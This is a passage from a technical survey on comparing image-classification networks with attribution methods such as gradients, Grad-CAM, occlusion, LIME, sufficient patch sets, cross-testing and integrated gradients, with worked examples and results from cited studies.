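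Researchers disagree about what causes the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues suspect it comes from meaningless local variation in the gradient, though they allow that the scattered pixels may matter to the network. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the speckle appears because networks fail to filter out irrelevant patterns. They put a patch of random noise in the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image and found that the trained network's gradient was still nonzero there.

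The gradient is an exact derivative, so the network's score does change slightly with those pixels, although Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. The experiment does show that sensitivity to a pixel is not evidence that the pixel helps with the task.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, scores regions instead of individual pixels. It uses a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Such a layer produces a stack of grids called channels, each of which holds one filter's responses at different positions in the image. If $H^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, the map is

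$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial H^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{relu}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, H^k_{ij} \right)$$

The first formula averages each channel's gradient to get the channel's weight. The second adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero, so regions that lower the class score disappear. Software then enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image. Networks A and B have no grid of positions, so Grad-CAM does not apply to them.

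### Differences that do not come from learned features

**Scale of the scores.** Doubling all of a network's logits (raw class scores) doubles its gradients without changing which class ranks first. The usual remedy is to rescale each map, for example by dividing it by the sum of its absolute values. At the input (2, 1), this turns A's gradient into (0.5, 0.5) and B's into (0, 1).

Rescaling removes the difference in overall sensitivity between the networks, which may be real. It also makes a map with very weak scores look as strong as any other. A few extreme pixels can still dominate the colour scale, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which removes differences among the highest-scoring pixels.

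**Probabilities and logits.** If $G_k$ is the gradient of the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the class's probability, the gradient of the probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(G_c - G_k)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before the final relu. With two classes, the formula reduces to $p_c(1 - p_c)(G_c - G_k)$. The factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but 0.0099 when it is 0.99, so a more confident network can have a map 25 times fainter even if its logits have the same gradients. With more classes, the probabilities also determine the weight of each competing class, so rescaling the maps does not fully remove the effect of confidence.

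Maps of single logits have a different problem. They can change when a network adds the same amount to every logit, as the brightness example showed. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this to strongly distort a network's Grad-CAM maps without changing its probabilities. Explaining the difference between the same two logits in each network avoids both problems, but the maps then cover only the contrast between those two classes.

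If researchers prefer a single output, the better choice may depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested maps on networks with a planted trigger. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while results for plain gradient methods varied widely between the two choices.

**Layer and resolution.** For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions in common ResNets and 14 by 14 in VGG-16, an older network. A map from this layer of VGG-16 can therefore look more precise even if both networks rely on the same part of the image. Averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid makes the two comparable but discards detail. Enlarging the coarser map makes it look more detailed without adding information.

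Maps at a common resolution can still differ because they come from layers at different depths. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) computed gradient-based maps at several layers of a network that detects tumours. The maps outlined cell nuclei in earlier layers and covered whole nuclei in deeper ones. Comparing an early layer of one network with a late layer of another could therefore show the same difference even if the networks were identical.

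**Downsampling noise.** Many convolutional networks shrink their grids by moving a filter two positions at a time, so different positions meet different filter weights. Herdt and colleagues give an example with the two-by-two filter

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the explained quantity is the sum of the filter's outputs, every two-by-two block of the gradient contains the same four numbers, whatever the image shows. Two networks that downsample at different points can therefore have different patterns in their maps without having learned different features.

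SmoothGrad cannot remove the pattern in this example because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy. Smoothing across neighbouring positions removes it, since each block averages 0.5, but also blurs small details. Herdt and colleagues tested more targeted remedies for maps of hidden layers. One averages the gradient over four slightly shifted versions at each downsampling step. Another replaces these steps with smoother ones trained to match the original outputs. This replacement lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet only from 73.29% to 73.12%, but it requires extra training, and the map then explains a slightly different network.

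Both remedies also did worse on a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with grey and measures the remaining class score, so a lower result is better. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and layers, the result was 16.2% higher with shifted gradients and 11.8% higher with replaced layers. Herdt and colleagues suggest that downsampling may make the original network rely on some pixels more than their neighbours. If so, part of the apparent noise is a real property of the network that smoothing hides.

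### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

A well-known comparison of gradient maps concerns adversarial training, a way to make networks resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the training goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f(x + \delta; \theta), y\big) \right]$$

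The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the error $\ell$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. The set $S$ keeps the change small, for example by limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 of its range.

Zhang and Zhu trained 11 networks on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256. All were ResNet-18s, so differences in downsampling could not explain differences between the maps. They trained nine with different forms of adversarial training and one with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal images, so the eleventh was an "underfit" network, trained on normal images to a similarly low accuracy.

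The comparison used SmoothGrad, with 100 noisy copies of each input and a noise level of 10%, to explain the logarithm of the class probability. Gradient methods were chosen partly because they had passed earlier randomisation tests. The maps of adversarially trained networks were much sparser and followed the outlines of objects, while those of the ordinary and underfit networks were noisier. Plain gradients led to the same conclusion.

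Zhang and Zhu interpret this as a shift from texture to shape. A map alone cannot establish that, since an outline contains both texture and shape, so they also measured accuracy on altered images. Stylising repaints an image in the style of a random painting, which changes textures but keeps overall shapes. Saturation pushes pixel values towards their extremes, which removes shading but keeps edges. Shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, which breaks up shapes but keeps local textures.

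| Caltech-256 test images | Ordinary | Underfit | Adversarially trained (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Strongly saturated | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 squares | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 squares | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The figures for altered images include only images that the network classified correctly before they were altered. The saturation result is the clearest, because the underfit network did little better than the ordinary one. The advantage on stylised images was small for Caltech-256 but larger for Tiny ImageNet, at 18.8% against 7.3%. The shuffling results are weaker evidence, because with 4 × 4 squares the underfit network accounts for more than half of the gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Much of that gap may therefore reflect generally lower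 accuracy.

Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape. But when they pushed pixel values towards grey, all the networks lost accuracy to a similar degree. They also warn that the difference may depend on the type of attack used in training, because networks trained against small spatial distortions did not show the same change in their maps.

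In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) confirmed that gradients were sparser after adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They found this in ResNet-18s they trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and in existing ResNet-50s for ImageNet. Even weak adversarial training that hardly reduced accuracy made the gradients sparser.

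Their explanation is easiest to see for a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, whose gradient is $w$. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. The gradients (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same length, but their sums are 2 and 1.41, so the penalty favours the sparser one. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training, but there is still no proof for deep networks.

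This explanation weakens the inference that sparse maps indicate reliance on shape. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change (an $\ell_2$ limit) instead of to each pixel, the penalty depends on the gradient's length and does not favor sparsity. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity with such training. But Zhang and Zhu's networks trained with an $\ell_2$ limit did about as well on the shape tests as those trained with a limit on each pixel, reaching 50.8% on strongly saturated Caltech-256 images. Sparsity and reliance on shape may therefore be separate effects, although the two studies used different datasets and only Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity numerically.

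A sparse gradient also does not mean that a network depends on fewer input features overall. B's gradient at (2, 1) is sparser than A's, but setting either input to zero reduces B's output to zero.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a trade-off in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made plain gradient maps sparser, raising their Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the weight. The maps also changed less when random noise was added to the image, but they changed more relative to changes in the network's logits. Two images with nearly the same logits could therefore have noticeably different maps, which makes it risky to base a comparison on a few images.

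Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether maps gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Maps from adversarially trained networks averaged 2.99, compared with 2.08 for maps from ordinary networks. People may find sparse maps more convincing whether or not they are more accurate, so comparing maps by eye could mislead.

The conclusion about texture and shape is less secure than the one about sparsity. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise that ordinary networks favour texture. The standard test for this preference is also in doubt. It uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background of such images and left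 the object's shape intact. This change to the images alone raised shape scores consistently across 86 networks.

Zhang and Zhu did not use this score, but their stylised images raise a similar problem, since a network could do better on them by tolerating unfamiliar textures without having learned more about shape. Their frequency tests are also consistent with this explanation. On Caltech-256 images with only coarse detail, an adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the ordinary one 15.8%. With only fine detail, they scored 3.6% and 16.5%. Coarse images preserve outlines better than textures, but they also preserve large patches of colour.

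## Comparing networks by hiding parts of the input

At (2, 1), network B's gradient for $x_1$ is zero, yet setting $x_1$ to zero changes B's output from 3 to 0. Occlusion methods measure effects like this directly by hiding parts of the input. Most need only the network's outputs, so they work even for two systems whose internals have nothing in common.

### Occlusion

For one network and one input, the basic algorithm has five steps:

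1. Run the network on the full input and record the explained quantity.
2. Divide the input into parts, such as square patches of an image.
3. Replace one part with a neutral value and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Run the network again and subtract the new value from the original one. The difference is the part's score.
5. Restore the part and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other part.

A comparison of two networks should hide the same parts of the input and use the same neutral value for both. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) write replacing hidden features with zeros as $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$, where $S$ is the set of features that stay visible. For A and B at (2, 1), there are four such sets.

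| Visible inputs | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Hiding $x_1$ lowers A's output by 2 and hiding $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so A's map is (2, 1). Hiding either input lowers B's output by 3, so B's map is (3, 3). Gradient times input gave the same map for A but (0, 3) for B. Occlusion is not complete, because each of B's scores counts the whole drop in output and together they add up to 6, twice B's output.

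Occlusion can also miss evidence that the input contains twice. If a network returns the larger of its two inputs and both are 2, hiding either one alone leaves the output at 2, so both inputs score zero. Hiding both would lower the output to 0. Similarly, if a network can recognise a car from either of two wheels, occlusion may give both wheels low scores.

The size of the hidden patches can decide the result. If one patch covers both $x_1$ and $x_2$, hiding it lowers A and B by 3 each, and their maps are identical. Smaller patches give more detail but may leave enough of an object visible for the score to stay high. They also take longer, since a 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,177 runs if the method hides one pixel at a time and 50 if it hides one square of a 7 by 7 grid at a time.

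RISE, a related method, hides random parts of the input over many runs and scores each part by the network's average output when that part was visible. The xaitk-saliency example *Qualitative Model Comparison with Saliency* uses a similar method to compare two object detectors, CenterNet and TPH-YOLOv5, on one photograph. It maps four objects that both detectors found, so the maps explain corresponding outputs. The 1,200 masks are divided into cells of 7 by 7 pixels, and each cell has a 70% chance of staying visible, because with cells this small the detectors would find nothing if too much of the image were hidden. Without a graphics processor, the maps took 469 seconds for TPH-YOLOv5 and 1,147 seconds for CenterNet.

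### LIME and optimised masks

LIME also hides random combinations of parts, but it fits a linear model to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the model is

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

and the coefficients $\beta_i$ form the map. For images, the parts are usually superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour.

This model fits network A exactly, with coefficients (2, 1). It cannot fit B exactly, because B's output depends on having both inputs at once. If all four versions in the table count equally, the best fit for B has coefficients (1.5, 1.5) and predicts 2.25 for the full input instead of 3. LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the original. As the weight of the version with both inputs hidden falls to zero, B's coefficients rise to (3, 3), while A's stay at (2, 1). Whether $x_1$ appears to matter more to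 A or to B therefore depends on how the versions are weighted.

Other methods search for a mask directly. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, use iGOS++, which Khorram and Li helped to develop. Let $m$ be a mask with values from 0 to 1, $I$ the image and $\tilde I$ a blurred copy of it. In simplified form, the search minimises

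$$f_c\big((1-m) \odot I + m \odot \tilde I\big) - f_c\big(m \odot I + (1-m) \odot \tilde I\big) + \text{penalties on } m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is the class probability when the marked region is blurred, which should be low. The second is the probability when only the marked region is sharp, which should be high. The penalties keep the region small and smooth.

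Such a search can stop at a poor solution. It can also find an adversarial mask, which lowers the probability by creating misleading patterns without covering the evidence. To reduce both risks, iGOS++ adds noise and follows gradients averaged along a path from the blurred image to the masked one. Jiang and colleagues used masks of 28 by 28 cells because this was the finest resolution at which iGOS++ worked consistently well across their networks.

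Optimised masks are slow to compute. In a benchmark from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), iGOS++ took 21.7 seconds per image. At that speed, 5,000 images would take about 30 hours for each network.

The same method can produce better maps for one network than for the other. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, in each layer, updates its description of every patch with information from other patches. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers.

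### Counting sufficient sets of patches

A single map can hide the fact that a network has several ways to recognise the same image. Jiang and colleagues therefore searched for many small sets of patches, each of which was enough for a confident prediction. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and replaced hidden patches with a blurred copy of the image. A set $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if

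$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(I)$$

and no smaller set within it reaches that level. Here $f_c$ is the probability of the class that the network ranks first on the full image. Trying every combination of 49 patches would take too long, so the search followed only the five most promising combinations at each stage.

Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the subsets, or sub-explanations, that kept at least half of the full image's probability. A high count means the network's confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, which they call compositional behaviour. They call a network disjunctive if it has many small sets of patches that are each sufficient on their own.

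At (2, 1), networks A and B each have one minimal sufficient set, which contains both inputs, but they have different numbers of sub-explanations. With $x_1$ alone, A keeps 67% of its output and B keeps none, so A has one sub-explanation at the 50% level and B has none. The network that returns the larger input has two sufficient sets at (2, 2), each with a single input, so it is disjunctive.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 13 networks, using the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. All but VGG19 were similar in size, and accuracies ranged from 74.5% to 82.1%. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The distilled transformers learned partly by imitating a convolutional network's outputs.

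| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations (at least 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, modernised | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
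| DeiT-S distilled | Distilled transformer | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.59 | 5.50 | 254 |

Most undistilled transformers and ConvNeXt-T had thousands of sub-explanations per image, while the other networks had hundreds. These gaps were much larger than the variation between retrained copies. Over three training runs, Swin-T averaged 6,349 with a standard deviation of 488, and ResNet50 averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68. The analysis takes 30 seconds per image for ResNet50 and 765 seconds for Swin-T. At that rate, analyzing 5,000 images with Swin-T would take about 44 days on one GPU.

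Jiang and colleagues trained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T to find out which part of the design mattered. They first reduced the area of the image that each layer combines. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales activations using their average and spread across channels, while batch normalisation rescales each channel separately using a batch of images. They also tried group normalisation, which rescales activations using groups of channels.

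| Sub-explanations (at least 50%) | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller area, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

The smaller area lowered the counts by about 40%. Batch normalisation lowered them by a further 78% in both networks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, so hiding the patches those channels respond to reduces confidence more. The strongest channels stood out more in these variants, but that does not show that they caused the lower counts.

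### Set size, fill and confidence

A larger set has more subsets, so a high count might only mean that a network needs more patches. A set of $k$ patches has $2^k - 2$ smaller, nonempty subsets. Based on the average number and size of the sets, ResNet50 has about 1,050 possible subsets per image and Swin-T about 2,300. Set size would then explain a roughly twofold difference, but Swin-T's count is 24 times ResNet50's.

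However, the averages understate the effect of set size. Two sets of eight patches have 508 smaller subsets in total, while a set of four and a set of twelve, which also average eight, have 4,108. Swin-T's count of 7,268 is higher than the 2,300 calculated from its averages. Much of the count must therefore come from unusually large sets, unless the procedure recounts a subset each time it reaches that subset by removing patches in a different order. The supplement shows that undistilled transformers need large sets for many images.

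The normalisation experiment is better evidence that size does not fully explain the difference. The two ConvNeXt-T variants with the smaller area each had 9.31 sufficient sets per image, with 6.56 patches per set under layer normalisation and 6.50 under batch normalisation, but their counts still differed by a factor of 4.6. A more direct test would compare the share of subsets that keep half the confidence for sets of equal size, but Jiang and colleagues do not report this.

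They did repeat the search for four networks with zeros in place of the blurred image.

| Network | Patches per set, blur | Patches per set, zeros | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

With zeros instead of blur, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T still had the most sub-explanations, but Swin-T had only about 6 times as many as ResNet50, down from 24. Swin-T's sets were smaller than ResNet50's with zeros but larger with blur, so the claim that transformers need larger sets depends on the fill, at least for this pair. Swin-T's higher count holds up better, since the sixfold difference with zeros occurred even though the averages imply roughly equal numbers of possible subsets. Some of the change may come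 from missingness bias, a distortion caused by the fill itself.

The counts also depend on how confident a network is. Suppose a network with two classes scores the right class 2 higher than the other on the full image and 1 higher on a set of patches. The right class then gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, so the set keeps 83% of the full-image probability and fails the 90% test. Multiplying all the network's scores by four changes none of its decisions, but the probabilities become 0.9997 and 0.982, and the set passes.

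Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the threshold for a related reason. If a network is unsure about the full image, a set of patches can keep 90% of the original class's probability while another class ranks first. They also point out that a set chosen from a grid is minimal only in whole patches, so it can include pixels that aren't needed. They instead look for a nearly minimal set of pixels that keeps the original class ranked first when every other pixel is set to zero after preprocessing.

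On 1,000 ImageNet images, these sets covered on average 23% to 25% of the image for three Inception networks, 13% to 14% for three ResNet-152s and 5% to 8% for three large ConvNeXts. But Kelly and colleagues note that a network can have a small set only if it copes well with images that are mostly blank. The sizes may therefore reflect tolerance of blank pixels as well as how much evidence a network needs. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) used the same search tool and found sets averaging about 4% of the image, with little difference between the three networks it tested.

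The regions can also have a different shape. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) runs the 90% search on superpixels, which follow the edges of objects better than squares do. But superpixels vary in size, so the number of regions in a set is a poor measure of how much of the image the network needs.

Even a set that passes every test may not contain the object. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), some sufficient sets for traffic lights and street signs consisted of pixels in the sky. Two search algorithms also found different valid sets for the same network. Two networks whose sets lie in different places may still be able to use the same evidence. Researchers can check this by showing one network the pixels chosen for the other.

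### Cross-testing

Jiang and colleagues compare networks with a method they call cross-testing. They compute an iGOS++ map on one network, then start from a blurred image and restore the original pixels in order of their map scores, highest first. After each step, they record the second network's probability for the class. The average height of the resulting curve is the insertion score $s$. A high score means the pixels important to the first network are also enough for the second to recognize the class.

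Some networks are more confident than others on every image, so Jiang and colleagues normalise the score:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $t$ is the second network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. With $t = 0.8$, $b = 0.1$ and $s = 0.6$, the normalised score is 0.71. The score can exceed 1 if a network is more confident on partly blurred images than on the originals. The ConvNeXt-T variant with batch normalisation reached 1.24 on its own maps.

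The table shows some of the normalised scores.

| Map computed on | Scored on VGG19 | Scored on ResNet50 | Scored on ConvNeXt-T | Scored on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| ResNet50 | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 |
| DeiT-S | 0.699 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S distilled | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.835 |

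Jiang and colleagues used all the scores to place 19 networks on a two-dimensional plot. They describe five rough clusters: older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, undistilled transformers and distilled transformers. The distilled transformers lay closer to the convolutional networks than the undistilled ones did. The batch-normalised variants stayed with the other ConvNeXts and Swins, although their sub-explanation counts had fallen towards those of ordinary convolutional networks. How gradually a network loses confidence is evidently a separate property from which pixels it depends on.

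The individual scores match the clusters less closely. VGG19's maps score higher on Swin-T than DeiT-S's maps do (0.824 against 0.788), although Swin-T and DeiT-S are both transformers. The distilled DeiT-S's maps also score higher than the ordinary DeiT-S's on all four networks in the table, including Swin-T. Some networks' maps seem to score higher on other networks in general, so a high score alone doesn't show that two networks are alike.

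Cross-testing copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds indicates how high a score can reasonably be. Jiang and colleagues found that these scores averaged 0.869 for Swin-T (standard deviation 0.052) and 0.885 for a ResNet50. VGG19's score of 0.824 on Swin-T is within one standard deviation of the Swin-T average, but ConvNeXt-T's 0.651 on VGG19 is far below both averages.

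As a further sign that the networks use different features, Jiang and colleagues report that averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet50-C2 gave 82.9% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three alone. Averaging several separately trained copies of one architecture often raises accuracy too, and they did not make that comparison.

### Why the scores are asymmetric

VGG19's maps score 0.823 on ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's maps score only 0.651 on VGG19. For ResNet50 and for Swin-T, too, the older network's maps work better on the newer network than the reverse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks use fewer features and that the newer networks probably use most of these and others.

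Suppose an older network recognises a hummingbird only by its beak, while a newer one recognises it by its beak or its wings. The older network's map reveals the beak, which is enough for both networks to recognise the bird. The newer network's map may first reveal the wings, which the older network cannot use.

This explanation works only if the newer network needs just one of the two cues, the beak or the wings. If it needed both, its map would have to reveal both, and the older network would do well. The older network's map would reveal only the beak, so the newer network would do badly, and the asymmetry would be reversed. Jiang and colleagues describe ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T as networks that combine many parts, which complicates the explanation.

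Scores can also be asymmetric when neither network's evidence contains the other's. At (2, 1), A and B both depend on both inputs. A's occlusion map ranks $x_1$ first. When the inputs are revealed in that order from (0, 0), B's output stays at 0 after the first input and rises to 3 after the second, so A's map has a normalised score of 0.25 on B. B's map ranks the inputs equally, and its score on A is 0.5, averaged over the two possible orders. The score on B is lower because B outputs 0 until both inputs are visible, so either order gives 0.25.

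Dividing each score by the score that the same network gets with its own map makes the comparison fairer. This changes little for VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T, because they score 0.944 and 0.947 with their own maps.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the networks differ in how much accuracy they lose when pixels are hidden. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing half of each image at random left DeiT-S with 70% accuracy and ResNet50 with 0.1%. A network this sensitive to missing pixels would do badly with most masks made for another network, whatever features the two share.

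The cross-tests that use zeros instead of blur support this alternative. VGG19's maps then score 0.709 on ConvNeXt-T, and ConvNeXt-T's maps score 0.317 on VGG19. The gap grows from 0.17 to 0.39, although changing the fill cannot change what the networks have learned. VGG19's maps also score only 0.617 on VGG19 itself, lower than on ConvNeXt-T.

The scores also depend on the quality of the maps. Jiang and colleagues repeated the cross-tests with Score-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's channels by their effect on the class score. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.632 on its own Score-CAM maps and 0.752 on VGG19's. If a method marks the wrong pixels for one network, that network's maps will give poor scores on every network, and the scores will be asymmetric even if both networks use the same evidence. This is less of a concern with iGOS++, because every network scores above 0.9 on its own maps.

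*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that altered images can differ so much from the training images that insertion scores rank poor maps above good ones. Revealing pixels in random order would help separate these causes, because it would show how well each network handles incomplete images in general. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Extracted features and random controls

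Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, ran a simpler cross-test. They computed maps on either EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, or a vision transformer. They multiplied each image by its map to extract the important pixels, then fed the result to the original network and to two smaller EfficientNets, B6 and B5.

The maps come from Grad-CAM and a version of Soundness Saliency, which searches for a mask that keeps the class probability high when pixels from another, randomly chosen image replace the hidden ones.

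| Images shown | Original network | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images (original network: B7) | 78.4% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Soundness Saliency from B7 | 74.1% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Grad-CAM from B7 | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Full images (original network: transformer) | 89.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Soundness Saliency from the transformer | 88.8% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Grad-CAM from the transformer | 58.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |

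With Soundness Saliency, the smaller EfficientNets lost only 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data. But they do not report how much of each image the masks kept, and a mask that removes little would preserve accuracy in any network. They also did not try random masks. They describe their test images as particularly difficult, but their footnote links to Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. The result may therefore not hold for classes that are hard to tell apart.

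Grad-CAM maps did much worse, even on the network that produced them. Kadir and colleagues stress that the resulting accuracy was similar across architectures. This is fair for maps from B7, with which all three networks kept 73% to 75% of their original accuracy. Maps from the transformer worked less well on another architecture, as the transformer kept 65% of its accuracy and the EfficientNets kept 56% to 58%. All the other scoring networks were EfficientNets, and the study cannot show whether transfer is asymmetric because it did not test maps from a convolutional network on a transformer.

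Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) tested both directions and included random masks. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves a chosen output when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the image fills the hidden pixels. They computed masks on a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, for 100 images that both networks classified correctly. They then kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from those.

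| Source of the 10% of pixels | Class probability on ViT-S/16 | Class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask from ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask from ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Each network performed well with the other's masks, even though the two networks' masks overlapped little. ViT-S/16 did about as well with ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks as with its own.

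Random pixels did well because they are spread over the whole image, which makes the missing pixels easy to estimate. A central box leaves most of the image far from any visible pixel. Much of the probability in the top two rows may therefore reflect how well the fill restores the image. At 10%, integrated gradients maps did worse than random pixels in three of the four combinations of networks. The exception was ConvNeXt-Tiny with its own maps, at 47.1% against 43.9% for random pixels.

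The random masks also show that, at both masking levels, at least half of the apparent asymmetry comes from how the scoring network handles incomplete images. ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks score 60.3% on ViT-S/16, while ViT-S/16's masks score 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a gap of 6.7 points. But ViT-S/16 also scores higher with random pixels. The gains over random pixels are 8.7 points on ViT-S/16 and 9.7 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the gap slightly reverses. When the masks keep 20% of the pixels, the same correction reduces the gap from 8.5 points to 4.1. Differences of a few points are uncertain because there are only 100 images and the probabilities vary widely between them.

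## Integrated gradients and maps of the difference between two networks

Occlusion scores generally do not add up to the output, and gradients can miss an input feature whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients addresses both problems by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Because this calculation is linear in the network's output, subtracting one network's map from another's gives a map of the difference between their outputs.

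### The formula and the straight path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input feature $i$ for a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. With a black baseline, the path consists of copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. The integral is the average gradient over these copies.

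The function $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$ shows why the average helps. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the function's full increase.

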